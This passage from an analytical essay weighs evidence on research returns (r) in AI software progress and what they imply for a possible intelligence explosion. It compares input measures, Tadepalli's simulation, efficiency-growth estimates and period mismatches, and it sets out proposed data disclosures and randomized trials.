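- Staff were also running many more AI agents by 2026. The condition concerns better models with the compute for running them held fixed, but the survey answer includes the benefit of additional copies.

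The current figure may be higher, mainly because 9% is an average over 16 points and recent models have probably added more than earlier ones. If the first eight points raised productivity by 17% and the last eight raised it 3.4-fold, the total increase would still be fourfold, but the last eight points would be at the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues believe the effect is increasing and do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration soon.

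Cunningham and colleagues' model also gives a much lower estimate. If companies choose their inputs well, the effect of one more ECI point is γ times the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers. They have no data on the actual share, but at an illustrative 5%, the effect is only 0.8% to 1.5% per point. Even with γ at 0.3, the share would have to exceed 51% to meet the condition. The gap between this estimate and 9% could mean that staff greatly overstate their gains, or that AI labor is worth far more than companies pay for it.

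The threshold depends on r. It rises slightly to 16% with the OpenAI example's r of 0.96 and falls to about 8% with the publication-based estimate of 1.89, in which case the 9% estimate would be enough for acceleration. But that combination breaks the consistency rule, because research effort in this condition includes experiment compute, which a count of papers does not measure.

The 6.5 is uncertain as well. It comes from comparing models trained with different amounts of compute, and better algorithms may raise scores by less when compute is fixed. If the true value were 4, each ECI point would have to add 25% to research effort. A general score may also be a poor guide to research ability, since a model could get much better at optimizing training code without improving as much at everything else the index covers.

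The table compares the way AI labor enters each model with the historical measure that would match it.

| Model | How AI labor enters | Matching historical measure | Measure used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | Equally productive copies, with better models converted into an equivalent efficiency gain | Cumulative work by researchers of constant quality | Mainly counts of researchers |
| Davidson and Houlden | A single total of efficiency units | Quality-adjusted labor, with past compute growth removed | Computer-vision estimate, adjusted |
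| Chan and colleagues | A workforce proportional to software quality | Quality-adjusted labor, with past compute growth removed | Papers |
| Tadepalli | Researcher-equivalents on the tasks AI can do | Research labor | Staff at AI companies |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Copies adjusted for capability, weighted by their share of research spending | Labor-and-compute index that includes AI labor | Labor and experiment compute, both growing at ln 3 |

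## How much does the input measure matter compared with other uncertainties?

In a simulation by Tadepalli, uncertainty about output growth matters about four times as much as uncertainty about input growth. That comparison depends on which estimates the simulation includes, and the simulation leaves out some of the most extreme estimates of both.

Tadepalli drew 200,000 sets of values for six quantities, including output growth and input growth. A draw counts as a software-driven explosion if the efficiency return and the capability return both exceed one. This happens in 49% of draws. Tadepalli warns that the 49% is not a probability, because the draws come from ranges chosen to span the published evidence. The efficiency return has a median of 1.07 and a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52.

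Tadepalli ranked the six quantities by how much learning each one exactly would reduce uncertainty about an explosion. Uncertainty here means the variance p(1 − p), where p is the probability of an explosion, and it is 0.25 when p is 0.49. Learning input growth would lower it to about 0.22 on average, an 11% reduction. Learning output growth would lower it to about 0.14, a 45% reduction. Learning all five quantities other than output growth would lower it by only 24%.

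Most of this difference comes from the width of the ranges. Output growth has a 95% range of 0.42 to 2.02, nearly a factor of five, while input growth runs from 0.64 to 1.15, less than a factor of two. Even if researchers knew input growth was exactly 0.86, the 95% interval for the efficiency return would narrow only to between 0.49 and 2.34.

The range of input growth is still wide enough to change whether r is above one. With output growth at its central value of 0.92, r is 0.92/1.15 = 0.80 at one end of the range and 0.92/0.64 = 1.44 at the other. The choice within this range matters to that question only if efficiency grows between 1.9-fold and 3.2-fold a year, and about half of Tadepalli's draws for output growth fall in that band.

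### Which input measures did the simulation include?

The upper end of the input range, 1.15, is the growth of staff and compute together in the OpenAI example. Tadepalli chose the lower end, 0.64, rather than measuring it, so that it would be proportionally as far below 0.86 as 1.15 is above it.

The range leaves out the sector-wide staff growth of 0.21 log points a year. With the published range, input growth accounts for about 15% of the variance in the logarithm of the efficiency return. If the range extended down to 0.21, that share would be about 60%, and input growth would matter more than output growth. The 11% therefore depends partly on a judgment about which measures were plausible.

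The range reasonably excludes an unsourced figure, but it also excludes a growth rate that has a source. Whitfill and colleagues cite Epoch AI data, without stating the years, in which OpenAI's staff grew 1.6-fold a year (0.47 log points), compared with 2.3-fold in the OpenAI example. Using the slower rate in the labor-and-compute index raises r from 0.96 to 1.07, so two published growth rates for the same company's staff put r on opposite sides of the threshold.

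The simulation also leaves out experiment compute. In the OpenAI example, holding compute fixed lowers the headcount estimate by a factor of four, while moving from one end of Tadepalli's input range to the other changes r by a factor of only 1.8.

### How fast is efficiency growing?

Estimates of output growth also vary more than the simulation allows. Tadepalli gives half the weight to an estimate of 1.17, based on the falling price of running open models at a fixed level of performance. Three training estimates of 0.99, 0.92 and 0.09 share the other half. The width of the simulated range depends on the average error margin of these estimates, not on the differences between them, so 0.09 lies far outside the range. Dropping the 0.09 estimate would raise average output growth to 1.08 and r to 1.26.

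The 0.99 comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which compared about 230 models released between 2012 and 2023. This estimate covers pretraining, the main stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The familiar figure of threefold progress a year is the same estimate, rounded up.

Whitfill and colleagues tried to include post-training, the later stages that teach a model to reason or follow instructions. They looked at growth in the length of software tasks that models can complete. Using two families of models trained with similar methods but different amounts of compute, they estimated how much task length rises with compute alone. They attributed the rest of the historical growth to better software, which gave an estimate of 1.27 log points a year, or about 3.5-fold. The 95% interval runs from about 2-fold to 37-fold.

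Writing for Epoch AI in February 2026, Anson Ho guessed that progress across all of training is about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. He based this guess on several weak estimates. One common method, comparing models of similar ability released at different times, can give absurd results. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with roughly a fifth of the training compute, which extrapolates to a 240-million-fold gain over a full year.

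At the other extreme, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small models with old and new methods and extrapolated the differences to larger ones. They could account for a 3,360-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.1-fold a year. But two changes whose benefits depend on the scale of training made up 88% of that gain in log terms. The other changes account for only the 2.6-fold gain mentioned earlier.

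The table divides each estimate by the index growth of 1.15 from the OpenAI example.

| Output included | Source | Yearly factor | Output growth | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, without scale-dependent gains | Gundlach and colleagues | 1.09 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Pretraining, all reconstructed gains | Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Pretraining | *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3 | 1.10 | 0.96 |
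| Pretraining and post-training | Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5 | 1.27 | 1.10 |
| Pretraining and post-training | Epoch AI | 10 | 2.30 | 2.0 |

At tenfold a year, whether r is above one no longer depends on the choice between a headcount and an index. In the OpenAI example, r would be 2.7 with staff as the input and 1.7 with spending deflated by the mixed price index. Holding compute fixed would still bring r below one. Ho's interval of 2-fold to 50-fold gives index-based values of r from 0.60 to 3.4, a much wider spread than the input measures produce for the same company.

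#### Gains that depend on scale

The lowest estimate is the most relevant to a takeoff with fixed hardware. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM, an older network design, grew with compute. Epoch AI reports that the advantage was 6.3-fold at 10^15 operations and 26-fold at 3 × 10^16.

If that pattern continues while training compute grows 4.1-fold a year, the trend Gundlach and colleagues use, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows 1.8-fold a year. An analyst who used the LSTM as the baseline would then record output growth of 0.59 log points a year, even if nobody had invented anything since the transformer. In that case, an analyst who used the transformer as the baseline would record zero growth.

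The two studies of pretraining differ on how much the transformer contributed. *Algorithmic progress in language models* credits it with a sevenfold gain, about 20% of the total in log terms. Gundlach and colleagues credit the move from LSTMs to early transformers with a 352-fold gain, or 72% of the smaller total they could account for.

Gundlach and colleagues' figure is a long extrapolation from models trained with at most about 10^18 operations to gains at around 10^23. Their total also leaves out post-training, better data and better ways of splitting text into tokens. The highest values they consider are a further threefold gain from data and 1.68-fold from tokenization. If both gains were that large and neither depended on scale, output growth would rise from 0.09 to about 0.23, and r would be 0.20, still far below one.

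Ho thinks faster overall progress makes a software explosion more likely, while dependence on training compute makes it less likely. On balance, Ho considers an explosion less likely than before but does not rule it out.

### Matching the period and scope

Dividing output growth by input growth gives a meaningful r only if both describe the same research over the same years. The years are easy to mismatch because the best efficiency data cover 2012 to 2023, while the best staff data begin in late 2022.

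Suppose research input grew by 0.5 log points a year until 2022 and efficiency grew by 1.10. Over matching periods, r is 1.10/0.5 = 2.2. Then companies start hiring faster, and input growth rises to 0.85. An analyst who divides the old efficiency growth by the new input growth gets 1.29, which is too low because the efficiency data mostly end before the extra researchers could have had much effect. If r really were 2.2, efficiency growth would eventually rise to 1.87, or about 6.5-fold a year.

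The opposite mismatch makes r too high. Dividing recent progress of tenfold a year (2.3 in natural log terms) by the older input growth of 0.5 would give an r of 4.6. Ho is unsure how fast software improved before the recent expansion of post-training, so applying the tenfold estimate to earlier years would require better evidence.

Tadepalli acknowledges a mismatch of this kind. The staff data mostly start in late 2022, while the running-cost data cover April 2024 to November 2025 and the training data go back to 2012. The simulation can't show how much this matters because it draws input growth and output growth independently. If faster hiring causes faster progress, high input growth should usually occur with high output growth, and their ratio should vary less than the simulation implies.

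Omitting an input can cause a similar error. The tenfold estimate includes gains from better training data, but an index of staff and compute leaves out what companies pay outside suppliers for that data. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data. If data made up 20% of research spending and grew fivefold a year, input growth would rise from 1.15 to 1.24, and r at tenfold progress would fall from 2.0 to 1.9. The 20% share and fivefold growth are assumptions, since Cunningham and colleagues found almost no estimates of what companies spend on data.

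Distillation raises a related problem. Epoch AI's example is DistilBERT, a smaller model that kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with about 3% of its training compute. Counting only DistilBERT's compute gives an efficiency gain of more than thirtyfold, but DistilBERT could not have been made without first training BERT.

Measuring output by pretraining gains alone causes the opposite problem. A company's research staff includes people who work on post-training, so they count as input even though their results don't count as output. As companies move researchers into post-training, pretraining gains may slow even if research as a whole is as productive as before.

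### What data do researchers want?

Cunningham and colleagues want companies to release the training compute of models built since 2024, because public estimates for those years are poor. They also ask for efficiency measurements at several scales, which would help separate the effect of new ideas from that of larger training runs. To measure research input, they want spending on each type of research compute over time, and staff numbers by seniority and by role (researcher or engineer).

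*Measuring AI R&D Automation*, by Chan and colleagues, rates how easily companies could collect similar data and how commercially sensitive they would be:

| Data | Use in estimating r | Feasibility | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly fall in compute needed for fixed performance | Output growth | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
| Researchers by team and seniority | Labor growth without sales or support staff | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
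| Compute by use | Growth of experiment and inference compute | Moderate to high | High |
| Compute share of research spending | Weights in the index | High | Moderate |

The measurement in the first row would address the largest uncertainty in Tadepalli's simulation and is the least sensitive to publish, but doing it well may require companies to train extra models that they never release. Chan and colleagues suggest publishing an industry average, which would be even less sensitive. That would be enough to estimate r for the industry, but not to match one company's progress to its own staff and compute.

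In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan and colleagues propose mandatory reports, which could also cover the pace of efficiency improvements. The reports would go to governments and outside auditors, so companies would not have to publish their most sensitive figures.

Labor and compute have grown together, so accounting data can't separate their effects. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* argues that experiments are the best way to get better evidence. Cunningham and colleagues propose a randomized trial that could provide some of it. A simple version would have four groups of teams: one with normal resources, one with twice the labor, one with twice the compute, and one with twice as much of both. If extra labor helped only when teams also had extra compute, the two would be strong complements.

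If doubling labor raises a team's progress by 19%, and progress varies between similar teams by about 50%, such a trial would need roughly 110 teams in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Measuring compute's weight would take more teams, about 600 per group, because the trial would have to distinguish a 41% gain from doubling compute (a weight of 0.67) from a 33% gain (the break-even weight of 0.56).

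Cunningham and colleagues suggest making the trial cheaper by using AI labor instead of human teams. A company could run hundreds of identical agents on the same research problem, varying only the number of agents and the compute they have for experiments. The results would apply most directly to automated research, but short, well-defined problems may need less compute than the work that improves frontier models.
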